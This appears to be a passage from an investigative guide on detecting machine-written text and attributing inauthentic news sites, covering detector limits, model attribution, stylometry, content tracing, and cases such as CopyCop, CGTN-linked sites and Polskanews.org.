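Some researchers require several detectors to agree. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) first checked its detectors on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017, then counted a news article as machine-written only if two out of three flagged it. Requiring agreement removes many false alarms if the detectors make different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found that this was true of Pangram's free model and Binoculars, which wrongly flagged the same old page about as often as chance would predict. But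 the free and paid Pangram models tended to miss the same machine-written texts, so agreement between them adds little.

Detection also depends on the length of the text. When Wu and colleagues asked a classifier to separate human, machine and machine-edited text, its score rose from 66 on passages of 64 tokens to 97 on passages of 512. The CopyCop articles averaged about 250.

### Edited text

CopyCop usually uses a model to rewrite journalists' articles. For such texts, Desai and colleagues ask separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. When the ideas were human and the prose was AI-written, the best general-purpose models recognised the prose as AI in about 77% to 81% of texts. This understates how well they would do on CopyCop's rewrites, because the test included texts in which a model changed only about 2% of the words.

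Whether such a light edit makes a text "AI" depends partly on the definition. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only if a model has changed enough of it. Other detectors can be stricter. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a study of 14,700 texts, found that they often flagged human writing after very minor polishing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that 80% of lightly edited academic abstracts were flagged.

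Screening already tends to catch exile outlets by mistake, and text detectors could add to these errors. A journalist who writes in her second language and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar could be flagged, even though she did all the reporting. Her first draft would be better evidence of authorship than any detector score.

### Languages other than English

Detectors miss much more machine-written text in languages other than English. On a multilingual test collection, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English machine-written texts, Pangram's free model caught 36% and Binoculars caught 15%. The collection included German and Russian but not French, and all its machine-written text came from models from about 2023.

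Predictability scores are the worst affected because models break words in Cyrillic, Greek or Arabic script, and in languages with many accents such as Polish, into more and smaller tokens. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) explains that this makes the probabilities less stable, so detectors that rely on them largely fail.

Training on the right languages solves much of the problem. The better of Wu and colleagues' two classifiers scored above 99 in all eight languages it was trained on and averaged 98 on other languages. But when machine-edited text was added as a third category, its average on unfamiliar languages was 76.

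Translation can also hide the use of a model. *AI use in American newspapers* tested this by translating 300 English articles into 12 languages. The detector classified 83% of the translations the same way as the originals, but only 75% of those in Vietnamese. Where the classification changed, it went from AI to human far more often than the reverse.

General-purpose models may also be less reliable outside English. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that the models it tested mostly mistook human-written Arabic articles for AI, and concluded that they could not be trusted as detectors. Newer models are much better in English, but Desai and colleagues' false-alarm figures exclude non-English texts. Before relying on any detector for, say, an Armenian site, an investigator should test it on Armenian newspaper articles from before 2022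 and on Armenian articles written by a current model.

### Which model wrote it?

General-purpose models are good at identifying which company's model wrote a text if the company is one of the three biggest. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, opinion pieces and news articles. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of those from the other eight companies. It correctly named the exact version of a recent model for only one of 1,792 texts.

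Attributing a text to the wrong model could send an investigator to the wrong company. Fable 5.2 and two other detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. The researchers think this fits reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output. If a fake outlet used Kimi K3, an investigator might ask Anthropic to search its records for a customer it never had.

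CopyCop is a hard case of this kind because its operators very likely ran altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers. Icard and colleagues checked this with RAIDAR, a test that has a model rewrite a text, on the assumption that the model will change machine-written text less than human-written text.

The test measures change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. Suppose a CopyCop article and a newspaper article are each 1,000 characters long, and neither gets longer when Llama rewrites it. If the edit distance is 300 for the CopyCop article and 500 for the newspaper article, their similarities are 1 − 300/1,000 = 0.70 and 1 − 500/1,000 = 0.50. If CopyCop articles score higher on average than newspaper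 articles, a model probably wrote them.

The researchers had seven models rewrite every article using seven prompts, such as "Polish this text in French". This took about 670 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. Three of the models were the versions of Llama 3 that Recorded Future had suggested, and the other four were Mistral, Zephyr (which is based on Mistral), Gemma and Qwen.

Five of the seven showed the predicted gap: the three Llama models, Zephyr and, most strongly, Mistral. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more than the newspaper ones.

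The result fits Llama 3 but doesn't single it out. If the model with the biggest gap were the most likely author, the result would point to Mistral, which neither Recorded Future nor VIGINUM had named. Icard and colleagues say the operators may have used a Mistral model. They also give a simpler explanation, that Llama 3 and Mistral generate text in similar ways and so give similar results on each other's text.

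To help decide between these explanations, researchers could run the same test on control articles written in French by each of the seven models. If Mistral also showed the biggest gap on the articles written by Llama, its strong result for CopyCop would not be evidence that CopyCop used Mistral.

The gap was also small. Once other factors were set aside, the collection an article came from explained only about 2% of the variation in similarity. A gap that size can be detected across thousands of articles, but it would be a very poor guide to the origin of a single one.

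### Who wrote it?

Stylometry means inferring who or what wrote a text from measurable habits of style. According to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers* (2026), classical methods count function words (such as "of" and "but"), patterns of sentence structure and short sequences of characters. These features are harder to disguise than vocabulary or subject matter because writers choose them mostly without thinking.

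These methods work best with a few candidates and a lot of text. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The same approach confirmed that R. P. Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which originally appeared under L. Frank Baum's name. Someone investigating a fake newspaper usually has short articles and no list of suspects.

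Rewriting a text with a language model removes much of the author's style. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, trained a program to recognise authors from their original writing, then had a model rewrite new texts by the same people to make them clearer and more professional.

| Texts | Authors | Right by chance | Right on originals | Right after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
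| Personal blogs | 50 | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Workplace emails | 20 | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| Reuters news articles | 25 | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The news result is less reassuring than it looks, because each Reuters journalist covered a fixed subject and the program was mostly recognising the subject. Rewriting made function words alone a much worse guide to who had written the news articles. A similar program might match a CopyCop article to a suspected propagandist only because the propagandist also writes about Ukraine.

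With 20 blog authors, eight original posts were enough to identify every one of them, but accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at about 50% as more text was added. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), matching rewritten personal stories to their originals by style failed for more than 85% of them.

General-purpose models can sometimes identify a writer without being given samples, because their training data included that person's work. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 31% of Reddit comments from the text of the comment alone. For people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year, it was right 69% of the time. It almost never identified people it reported as unfamiliar.

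The models would therefore be more likely to recognise a well-known blogger who secretly writes for a front than an anonymous employee who has published nothing else. Rewriting the text gives some protection, since it cut Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy in attributing Reddit comments from 17% to 10%. Identifying writers this way could also expose an exile journalist who publishes anonymously for good reason. It could also point to the wrong person, because Opus 5.5 could imitate some Reddit users well enough that it then attributed the imitations to them.

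### Traces of the operator's language

Some traces survive because they come from the operator's language or view of a subject rather than their style. One example is the International Burke Institute's phrase "Svetofor coalition". OpenAI thinks a Slavic speaker drafted some of the institute's articles and that software translated them.

The spelling "svetofor" suggests Russian in particular. OpenAI notes that several Slavic languages use this word for a traffic light, but the Ukrainian form is *svitlofor* and the Bulgarian is *svetofar*. Another of the institute's reports on Germany calls the country "it", then switches to "she" in "And she needs politicians". The Russian word for Germany is feminine, but this is weaker evidence, since some English speakers also call countries "she".

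Neither clue shows where the writer was or who paid them. Israel, where the institute says it is based, has a large Russian-speaking population, so an honest Israeli institute could make the same mistakes. OpenAI's finding that the institute's promoters used ChatGPT from Russia is much stronger evidence.

A model can also leave language traces of its own. Some of CopyCop's French articles contain mixtures such as "But may be que" and "Toutef however". Icard and colleagues attribute these to the model switching between languages, so they are weak evidence of an English-speaking author, even though the network's likely operator is American. The ten-point checklist is better evidence about the people behind the sites. It is in English with French phrases quoted, which suggests that they wrote their instructions in English, although many people whose first language isn't English do the same.

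### Machine-written does not mean fake

Many real newspapers publish machine-written articles. In the American survey, the detector flagged 81% of the weather articles from Advance Publications, which owns several well-known local news sites and discloses its use of AI for weather reports. It also flagged 4.5% of recent opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Some of the flagged pieces carried the names of US senators and Nobel Prize winners, so readers could easily find out who was making the argument.

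Machine-written articles deserve more checking because, in the same survey, they were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims. But an invented claim in a weather report is usually a mistake, and a detector can't distinguish mistakes from deliberate lies.

Detecting false news is a separate problem from detecting machine-written text. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) had models write 6,798 fake news articles, some entirely invented and others mixing false claims into true stories. The best fake-news detectors caught nearly all the invented stories but were unreliable on the mixed ones. A perfect detector of machine-written text would have flagged all 6,798 articles, but it would also have flagged an accurate article written by a model.

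## Tracing copied and rewritten content

Most fake outlets take their articles from other sources. Finding the original can show whose material an outlet is passing on, which a detector of machine-written text can't do. It can also link two sites if both carry versions of an article that hardly anyone else published.

Investigators can look for identical sentences, shared runs of words or similar meaning. Searching for similar meaning finds the most heavily disguised copies, but it also gives the most false matches.

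### Identical sentences

The simplest program splits every article into sentences, ignores capitals and punctuation, and lists the sentences that appear in more than one article. For a single article, an investigator can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine or use a tool such as the Information Laundromat. Such a search would have exposed most of the International Burke Institute's copied papers.

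Suppose a local newspaper writes, "The mayor secretly sold the town reservoir to a foreign company," and a fake outlet copies the sentence but changes "foreign" to "French." A program that looks for identical sentences would miss this one. It would still catch the article if the outlet had copied the other sentences unchanged, so researchers usually measure the share of an article's sentences that also appear in another article.

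Icard and colleagues looked for shared sentences among articles on CopyCop's French sites. About 260 articles (nearly 10%) shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with about 60 (2.5%) in the newspaper sample.

Part of the gap may come from length. The median CopyCop article had 14 sentences and the median newspaper article had 18, so more than half of a typical CopyCop article was shared once eight sentences matched, against ten for a newspaper article. Standard text at the foot of a page also makes up a larger share of a short article. But the researchers removed duplicates before measuring, so the figure leaves out articles that the operators republished whole.

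The researchers compared CopyCop's articles only with one another, so the 10% measures how much the operators reused their own material, not how much they took from real newspapers. Searching for the newspapers' sentences would probably find little, because the operators' leaked instructions told the model to change the wording and leave out other media. The model's published checklist listed the outlets it had removed, including the French magazine *Le Point*.

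Reused rewrites still help link sites. If two sites carry articles based on the same *Le Point* story, their operators may have read it independently, but if the articles share eight model-written sentences that appear nowhere else, one site almost certainly copied the other or both got the text from the same operator.

### Shared runs of words

A program can catch light editing by comparing the runs of three consecutive words in each sentence. The newspaper's sentence about the mayor has 11 words, so it has nine runs, from "the mayor secretly" to "a foreign company". Changing "foreign" to "French" alters only the last two. The two versions share seven of their 11 distinct runs, so their similarity is 7/11, or 64%.

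Longer runs of words give fewer accidental matches, but changing a single word disrupts more of them. With runs of five words, the same two sentences share five of nine runs, or 56%. Programs that compare millions of articles keep only a small sample of each article's runs, chosen by the same rule for each article, which gives nearly the same result much faster.

Matching three-word runs works well when a copier trims paragraphs or swaps names, but it fails when someone rewrites the whole sentence. For example, "A foreign firm now owns the local water supply after a hidden deal with the mayor" tells much the same story as the newspaper's version but shares no three-word run with it, so it scores zero, as a French translation would.

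### Similar meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses three. Suppose the newspaper's sentence becomes (3, 2, 1), the rewritten sentence (2, 3, 1) and a sentence from a football report (0, 1, 3).

The usual measure is cosine similarity. The program multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. The newspaper's sentence and the rewrite score (6 + 6 + 1) / (√14 × √14) = 13/14, or 0.93. The newspaper's sentence and the football report score 5 / (√14 × √10), or 0.42.

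A multilingual model can trace copied or rewritten text across languages. The *Technical Report on FIMI Threats* (2024) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, describes a site called the Boston Times that carried English translations of articles from the Russian news site Gazeta. An English text search would not have found the originals.

A high score can also mean that two articles cover the same subject. Icard and colleagues used vectors to pick newspaper articles close enough in subject to compare with CopyCop's. Two reporters who independently covered the same press conference would also write articles with similar vectors. A denial can score highly too. "The mayor did not sell the town reservoir to a foreign company" would probably score higher against the original than the rewrite does, so a newspaper that debunked the story could look like a copier.

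An investigator therefore has to read the best matches. A rewritten article often keeps the original's quotations, pictures and order of facts, and sometimes its mistakes. If both articles misspell the mayor's name in the same way, the second writer almost certainly didn't do independent reporting.

### The CGTN sites

Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* describes 11 sites that republished stories from CGTN, China's state broadcaster. Ten were active, and the other showed only an unfinished template. CGTN had published all the originals in English. The sites' English pages usually summarized them, while the French, Spanish and Vietnamese pages often carried translations.

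Graphika could find the originals without vectors because every article had a "Reference(s)" box at the bottom that linked to the CGTN story. Graphika never saw the box list any other source. Some pictures still had CGTN's logo. The summaries were full of emojis and flowery phrases such as "lighting up the path", and some ended with a line apparently left over from instructions about the audience, such as "For young global citizens and business innovators."

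Graphika found that the sites' publication times also generally matched CGTN's. For example, CGTN published one article at 4:30 a.m. Beijing time on 26 June 2025. All ten active sites carried a version of it, and their source code listed the publication time as 8:30 p.m. GMT on 25 June, which is the same moment.

These matches show that the content came from CGTN, but not that CGTN ran the sites. VIGINUM made that connection in June 2026. According to Domino Theory, VIGINUM also found that articles on Actu Méridien, the network's French site, varied unusually little in sentence length and punctuation, which is typical of AI text. Its clearest evidence against CGTN was a login trace left by the site's administrator, which identified him as a senior project manager at CGTN's digital arm.

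### Who copied whom

A similarity score doesn't show which text was copied from the other, or whether both were copied from a third, such as a press release. The two sentences about the mayor are 64% similar whichever of these happened. Sometimes a text contains a clue to its source, like another outlet's logo or a phrase that makes sense only in Russian, but a good rewrite may have none.

Publication times can show which of two sites copied the other. If one site repeatedly publishes its version of a story about an hour after the other, the later site probably copied the earlier one. Both could still be drawing on a third source, so the investigator should look for an even earlier version.

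A single match to the minute is weaker evidence when outlets schedule articles for the hour or half-hour, as many do and as CGTN apparently did at 4:30. Two sites that publish only at those times would choose the same one of the day's 48 slots by chance about 2% of the time. Five such matches in a row would happen about once in 255 million tries, so the repetition makes the CGTN evidence strong.

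The matches in publication time are also suspiciously exact. A program monitoring CGTN's website would need some time to detect a new article, summarise it and translate it into three languages. The operators may have had the articles before CGTN published them, which would point to insiders. Their software may instead have copied the original publication time along with the text and posted the pages later, which an outsider could also do.

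An investigator could test this by loading the sites every minute after a CGTN story appears. The network's posts on X linking to the articles would also help, since users can't change the time X records for a post. Checking dates against an outside record is a good precaution with any site, because most publishing software lets the operator enter any date. Archived copies are safer evidence than a site's own dates, although they show only that a page existed by a certain date.

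### FakeCTI: matching ideas

Operators can change a site's address or an article's wording more easily than they can abandon the story they want people to believe. In 2025, Cotroneo and colleagues used this principle to build FakeCTI, a dataset of 12,155 false or misleading articles from 149 sources. The researchers labelled each article with one of 43 campaigns and, where they knew it, one of 11 named operators. The labels come from investigations that Wikipedia pages cite, and the campaigns range from hoaxes about the 2016 US election to dubious medical advice.

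A small version of Llama 3 first reduces each article to short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. The newspaper's sentence about the reservoir would become "mayor, sold, town reservoir". The method then matches each statement to the campaign it fits best and assigns the article to the campaign with the most matches.

The researchers compared three ways of casting these votes:

- The first compares the words in a new statement with those in each campaign's known statements, giving more weight to rare words.
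- The second compares vectors instead of words.
- The third uses DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained to recognise each campaign's statements.

A trained language model had the best accuracy, 94%. The word-based method needs less computing power, but it still depends on wording. For example, it might reduce the rewritten sentence about the mayor to "foreign firm, owns, local water supply", which shares only the word "foreign" with anything in the original.

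The model's statements were often wrong. Cotroneo and colleagues wrote out the correct statements by hand for ten articles and reported that the model found 70% of them, and that 67% of its statements were correct. Their counts for the individual articles are less favourable, with only 58 of the model's 118 statements (49%) matching one of the 80 written by hand. From a hoax in which Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, the model left out the pope's remark that he disagreed with Trump on some issues. Voting probably hides many of these errors, because an article can go to the right campaign even if several of its statements are wrong.

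The 94% also comes from a fairly easy test. Every article in FakeCTI belongs to a known campaign, so the model only had to choose the right one from a list. The trained model always chooses a campaign, even for an accurate article from an honest newspaper. Many of the campaigns have their own subjects, so the model can identify one of them largely by recognising advice about eczema. Two Russian operations that both accuse the same Ukrainian minister of corruption would be much harder to separate.

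Some stories have little to do with the operator's aim. A fake newspaper called the Houston Leader reported that Lady Gaga's halftime show would include a Muslim tribute. FakeCTI attributes the story to the film company Regency, which was promoting its film *A Cure for Wellness*. Analyzing the story's ideas would not lead a model to a film company unless someone had already exposed the campaign and the model had learned its stories.

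People who believe a false story also repeat its ideas, so matching ideas can show which campaign's story an article contains, but not who wrote the article. Storm-1516's stories now appear in real Turkish newspapers, and a system that matches ideas would attribute those articles to Storm-1516 even if the editors had been fooled.

### Syndication or laundering?

Honest newspapers also publish a lot of copied text. Hundreds print the same Associated Press reports, and small ones often run press releases almost unchanged. If 40 newspapers carry one agency story, a program that compares them will report 780 matching pairs, none of which shows a hidden connection. An investigator should ignore text that many established outlets carry, just as they would ignore a server that hosts thousands of unrelated sites.

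The remaining matches need a closer look to separate syndication from laundering. In syndication, an outlet republishes someone else's work with permission and normally credits it. In laundering, the outlet hides either where the material came from or its own connection to the source. The distinction doesn't depend on the source's politics. According to Chinascope, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua distributes 15,000 news items a day in 11 languages and gives newsrooms free content. A newspaper that prints one of these items under Xinhua's name is syndicating it, even if it is propaganda.

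Readers can't always tell from a source credit who chose a story. The CGTN sites linked to CGTN under every article, so a careful reader could see where each story came from. But the sites posed as independent outlets, so that reader still wouldn't know that CGTN staff had picked the stories.

DFRLab's *Fake Cameroonian news sites spread pro-Russia, anti-France content* (2024) describes a clearer case, the website of Ebene Media TV. Nearly 10,000 of its articles, or 24.2%, appeared to be copies from French-language sources, including Russian state media. Copying on that scale could be laziness or a way to earn advertising money, so the choice of subjects is better evidence of motive. The site published 9,190 articles about France and only 171 about Cameroon, which makes much more sense for someone interested in France's reputation in Africa than for a Cameroonian newsroom.

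Newspapers for Chinese communities abroad are harder to classify. MIT Technology Review's *It's still a challenge to spot Chinese state media social accounts* (2023) reports that they often publish articles jointly with China News Service, a state agency. A subsidiary of the agency built the websites of 36 such publications on six continents. Some of these newspapers have been accused of being controlled or even owned by the agency, the main example being the California-based China Press. Neither shared articles nor a shared web developer can establish whether the agency controls or owns a newspaper. A willing partner would print the same text as a secretly owned newspaper, and the developer may just have been offering a cheap service. An investigator would need company records or someone who had worked there.

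*Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also emphasizes control. It examines two networks, Haixun and SeaPRwire, that hostile campaigns might use in Singapore. It applies the term "suspected inauthentic news sites" to sites that present themselves as independent outlets from different regions but have a common origin. Under this definition, carrying the same press release doesn't make unrelated newspapers a network, whereas sites with one hidden owner count as one even if they share no text.

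In doubtful cases, the investigator can ask the news agency whether the outlet is a customer, and can compare the copies with the originals to see whether credit lines are missing. A few missing credits prove little, and even the loss of every credit may be innocent, because some software copies only the headline and the body. It is much more suspicious if the outlet has replaced the agency's name with an invented reporter's.

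### When a model rewrites everything

Rewriting is now so cheap that an operator can do it to every article. The methods differ a lot in how much they lose.

| Method | What it can still find | Usefulness after rewriting | Common false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical sentences | Quotations, and rewrites that the operator reuses | Low | Agency stories |
| Shared runs of words | Quotations, long names and titles | Low | Press releases |
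| Vectors | Articles with the same facts, in any language | High for unusual stories, low for major news | Honest reports of the same event |
| Statements, as in FakeCTI | Known campaign stories | Probably high, if someone has already labelled the campaign | People who believe the story |
| Publication times | The order in which versions appeared | High, if the times are genuine | Outlets with similar schedules |

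The two word-based methods are most likely to find matches in quotations, which a model should copy word for word when it rewrites an article, since altering a quotation fabricates one. But CopyCop's articles contain few quotations, typically in one or two of an article's 14 sentences. If the model has also translated the article, even those won't match the original.

Vector comparison works much better on rewritten text, but it works poorly on major news. On the day after an election, thousands of honest articles report the same results, and a rewritten article will resemble all of them. The method is more useful for local stories. A story about a reservoir in one small town has perhaps three possible sources, and an investigator can read them all.

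An operator who takes everything from one source also copies that source's choice of stories, which rewriting doesn't disguise. If an honest world news site covers the same story as CGTN three times in ten, and each choice is independent, ten matches in a row would happen by chance about once in 170,000 tries. But an honest site that specialises in China might match eight times in ten, and ten in a row would happen about 11% of the time. That site would need about 50 matches in a row for the run to be as unlikely. Investigators should therefore first measure how often genuine sites on the same subject match the suspected source.

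CopyCop is harder to catch this way because its filler comes from many ordinary outlets. One rewritten article about Jeffrey Epstein drew on or mentioned *Le Point*, the encyclopedia *Britannica*, an environmental site and a French conspiracy site, so no single source stands out. The few invented stories have no source article, so the investigator has to look for the earliest version. The site that published it is a good place to start looking for the operator.

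## From a cluster to a named operator

After finding a cluster, investigators usually want to know who runs it. "These sites have the same operator" and "the operator is X, who works for Y" are separate claims, and an investigator can be nearly certain of one while only guessing at the other.

The evidence that several sites share an operator is mostly technical. A private server or a reused account code can show that the same people had access to the sites without identifying them. Naming the operator takes evidence that leads to a real person or organisation, such as a login record, a payment, a witness or an admission. Naming a sponsor takes evidence that someone else paid the operator or gave the orders, which a server almost never provides. For example, if an American in Moscow ran 300 pro-Russian websites, his servers would look the same whether he was a contractor or an enthusiast.

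A campaign's political alignment isn't enough to identify its operator. The Illiberalism Studies Program's *DeZinformacja* describes a Polish-language campaign that used more than two dozen invented personas and broke into websites to plant fabricated source material. The campaign suited Russian interests, but nobody had attributed it to Russia.

### Adding up the clues

Suppose an investigator has a known fake newspaper and a list of suspicious sites, about one in 100 of which has the same operator as the newspaper. For any site on the list, the odds of a shared operator start at 1 to 99. Each clue multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the clue is if the two sites share an operator than if they don't. For example, if half of this operator's sites are on one server but only 1% of the unrelated sites are, finding a site there multiplies the odds by 50.

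| Clue | Multiplies the odds by | Odds of a shared operator |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 99 |
| Rare shared server | 50 | About 1 to 2 |
| Same registration day | 10 | About 5 to 1 |
| Same template | 2 | About 10 to 1 |

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of about 91%, which looks strong for three clues that anyone can look up.

But the multiplication works only if the clues are independent. A reseller might register a batch of domains in one day, put them all on one server and sell them to unrelated customers. Any two sites on the server would then probably have the same registration day, so the matching day adds no evidence that they share an operator. The investigator should multiply by 50 and by 2 but not by 10, which makes the odds 100 to 99, or about even. The server is also a weaker clue if the reseller has many customers on it. If it multiplies the odds by only 5, they end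 at about 1 to 10.

The starting odds matter just as much. If only one site in 10,000 on the list belonged to the operator, all three clues together would still leave the odds at about 1 to 10.

Investigators rarely know the multipliers this precisely. The arithmetic is still useful because, to do it, they have to consider how common a trait is among unrelated sites and whether two clues have the same cause.

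Uncertainty also builds up as claims are combined, even when the evidence for each is good. Suppose the investigator is 91% sure that a site belongs to a cluster, 80% sure that a certain man runs the cluster, and 70% sure that, if he does, a foreign government pays him. The chance that the government is paying for the site through him is 0.91 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 51%.

### CopyCop, Dougan and the GRU

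Recorded Future says that John Mark Dougan very likely runs CopyCop's sites with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a think tank in Moscow, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. These claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

The technical evidence concerns Dougan. Recorded Future reports that his personal projects, including DarkPulsar and Skryty, almost certainly share a server in Russia with CopyCop sites. In March 2025, another DarkPulsar address showed a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with language models, which fits Dougan's remarks about running an uncensored model. But elsewhere in the report, Recorded Future describes the Skryty registrations as only "likely" tied to him. The shared server therefore links CopyCop to Dougan no more firmly than the projects themselves are linked to him.

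Dougan's admission in 2024 that he owned a batch of the sites fills some of this gap. It is strong evidence because it did him no obvious good. But it covered only those sites, and he enjoys provoking the people who write about him, so he might claim more than he had done. His denial of any Russian operation is weak evidence either way, because he would make it whether or not he was guilty.

The evidence about sponsorship comes from documents and governments. Recorded Future cites the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury for the links between Dougan, the center and the GRU. The *Post*'s October 2024 article relied on Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained, and the Treasury sanctioned the center about two months later. Hock has since reported on hacked files that describe a Russian think tank financing Dougan's work.

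| Claim | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The sites share an operator | Servers and subdomains | Recorded Future doesn't explain every step |
| Dougan runs them | A server he seems to use, and his own statements | He admitted to only some of the sites |
| A think tank supports him | Leaked and hacked files, and a sanctions notice | Outsiders can't examine all the files |
| The GRU pays and directs | Leaked documents and the sanctions notice | Both may come from the same intelligence |

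A sanctions notice is a formal accusation by a government that can be held to account for it, but the Treasury doesn't have to publish its evidence or prove the case to a criminal court's standard. The Treasury may also have used the documents that the *Post* saw. If so, the two sources count as one piece of evidence, like the server and the registration day in the reseller's batch. If the hacked files are genuine, they add more, because they seem to have come out separately.

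Even the full chain of evidence doesn't show that Dougan wrote everything on the sites. Recorded Future attributes part of the network's activity to him and thinks the center probably prepared most of the fabricated stories.

### What only an AI company can see

CopyCop's investigators had to work without an AI company's account data. An AI company can see details such as where users connect from, when they are active, which language they write in and what they ask for.

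Social media users would have seen English posts praising a think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI saw that the promoters wrote their instructions in Russian, connected through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and asked ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. An honest Russian speaker might well want help with English, but would have little reason to hide being Russian. One user also kept requesting Russian summaries of Telegram channels, presumably for a Russian-speaking colleague or manager.

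Dark Clark, the Russian operation behind the Social Research Center, revealed even more because its operators used ChatGPT to write to their superior. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that they discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire. OpenAI concluded that they probably controlled the center, since an ordinary employee or an observer would not set salaries.

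Outsiders had already noticed parts of this operation. In March 2026 the fact-checkers at Lupa Media debunked a TikTok video claiming that Ecuador's government used shell companies to recruit its citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May the Bolivian government denied a fake recording in which a water company employee warned that La Paz was about to lose its water supply. Fact-checkers had no reason to connect either fake with research on the Indian diaspora, but OpenAI could link them because the same people were writing reports about all of it.

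Prompts can also reveal a user's employer. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes accounts that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose users were working on "cyber special operations", including plans for influence campaigns.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can find the published posts and confirm that the institute copied its articles, but they have only OpenAI's word that the users were in Russia. OpenAI has reasons not to publish the accounts. Full logs would expose private conversations, possibly including those of people it had misjudged, and would show operators what had given them away. According to Bot Mutiny, the company shared information on Dark Clark with the authorities, but readers can't use that to check the claim.

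Another AI company can partly check an attribution. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked it to an actor that OpenAI had stopped the year before under the name "A2Z". Separate records from two firms are more convincing than records from one, though in this case OpenAI made the connection itself.

The accuser may also have an interest in the case. OpenAI describes a Chinese network that criticised American tariffs and was connected to accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI was investigating people who were probably attacking it, so outside evidence matters more here, though the company may be right.

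Operators who run a model themselves, as CopyCop's do, keep their prompts on their own servers, where only a hacker, an informant or the police could obtain them. Future operators may do the same after reading OpenAI's reports. Investigators would then have to rely on what the site and its makers leave in public.

### Polskanews.org

The Polskanews.org case shows how much those public traces can establish. DFRLab's *Polskanews.org* (2026) reports a joint investigation with the forensics firm Erebus into the Polish-language news site, which launched in August 2020. The usual checks of registration records, certificates and image data found little, so the investigators went through 3,278 archived copies of the site's pages.

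The investigators first showed that the site had lied about its staff. The X account of a contributor called "Marek Kołodziejczyk" used a mirrored photograph taken from a real man's profile on the Russian social network VKontakte. They also found no professional profile, social media account or byline elsewhere for the managing editor.

The most interesting clues were in the pages' code. In four articles from October and November 2020, hidden tags marked Russian as the document's main language and the Polish text as an exception. A Polish writer's word processor would normally mark Polish as the main language. Another headline began with a Cyrillic С in place of a Latin C. The two letters look the same and share a key on a standard Russian keyboard, so a typist who forgot to switch languages would not notice. When the publishing software built the page's web address from the headline, it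 turned the Cyrillic letter into a visible code.

That single keystroke left traces on 23 archived pages. DFRLab counted 125 instances of Cyrillic in the archive, but they came from only 24 patterns. Some of the Cyrillic was innocent, such as the name of Ukraine's border guard in a source credit, so the investigators had to separate these cases from the suspicious ones.

In two articles, the Polish letter ó had occasionally become the Cyrillic у, which has the same sound. One of the articles had 21 correct letters and three wrong ones. These errors are good evidence of a computer set up for Cyrillic, but not of the typist's native language. DFRLab attributes them to the reflexes of someone who probably spoke Russian natively, and argues that they required human reasoning about sounds. That inference is doubtful because older Windows software could produce the same errors. It stored letters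 as numbers whose meaning depended on the computer's regional settings, and 243 meant ó in the Central European set and у in the Cyrillic one. A Russian computer that misread a few words of a Polish document would replace ó with у in only those words.

The site's working hours are evidence against a Polish newsroom. From May 2020 to April 2023, before the operators automated much of their publishing, they worked mainly on weekdays between 06:00 and 16:00 GMT. That is a 9 a.m. start in Minsk and Moscow all year. In Warsaw it is 7 a.m. in winter and 8 a.m. in summer, so Polish staff would have had to change their starting time whenever the clocks changed. But the hours fit Minsk, Moscow and Istanbul equally well, because all three cities keep the same time.

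The case for attributing the site to Belarus rests on what it published and who shared it. Its early articles blamed Poland for the protests that followed Belarus's disputed presidential election of August 2020. Two days before Poland's election in October 2023, it claimed the ruling party had gathered data on people who attended an opposition march and passed it to prosecutors. No other Polish outlet reported the story, but two Belarusian Telegram channels repeated it in Russian. Four days after the vote, the site stopped publishing original articles in its opinion and military sections.

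DFRLab also notes that the site launched four days after the Belarusian protests began. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the investigators' data go back to May 2020, and one upload folder for that month holds a screenshot dated 23 May. Unless the operators backdated this material, they were working on the site almost three months before the protests began. They may still have chosen the launch date because of the protests.

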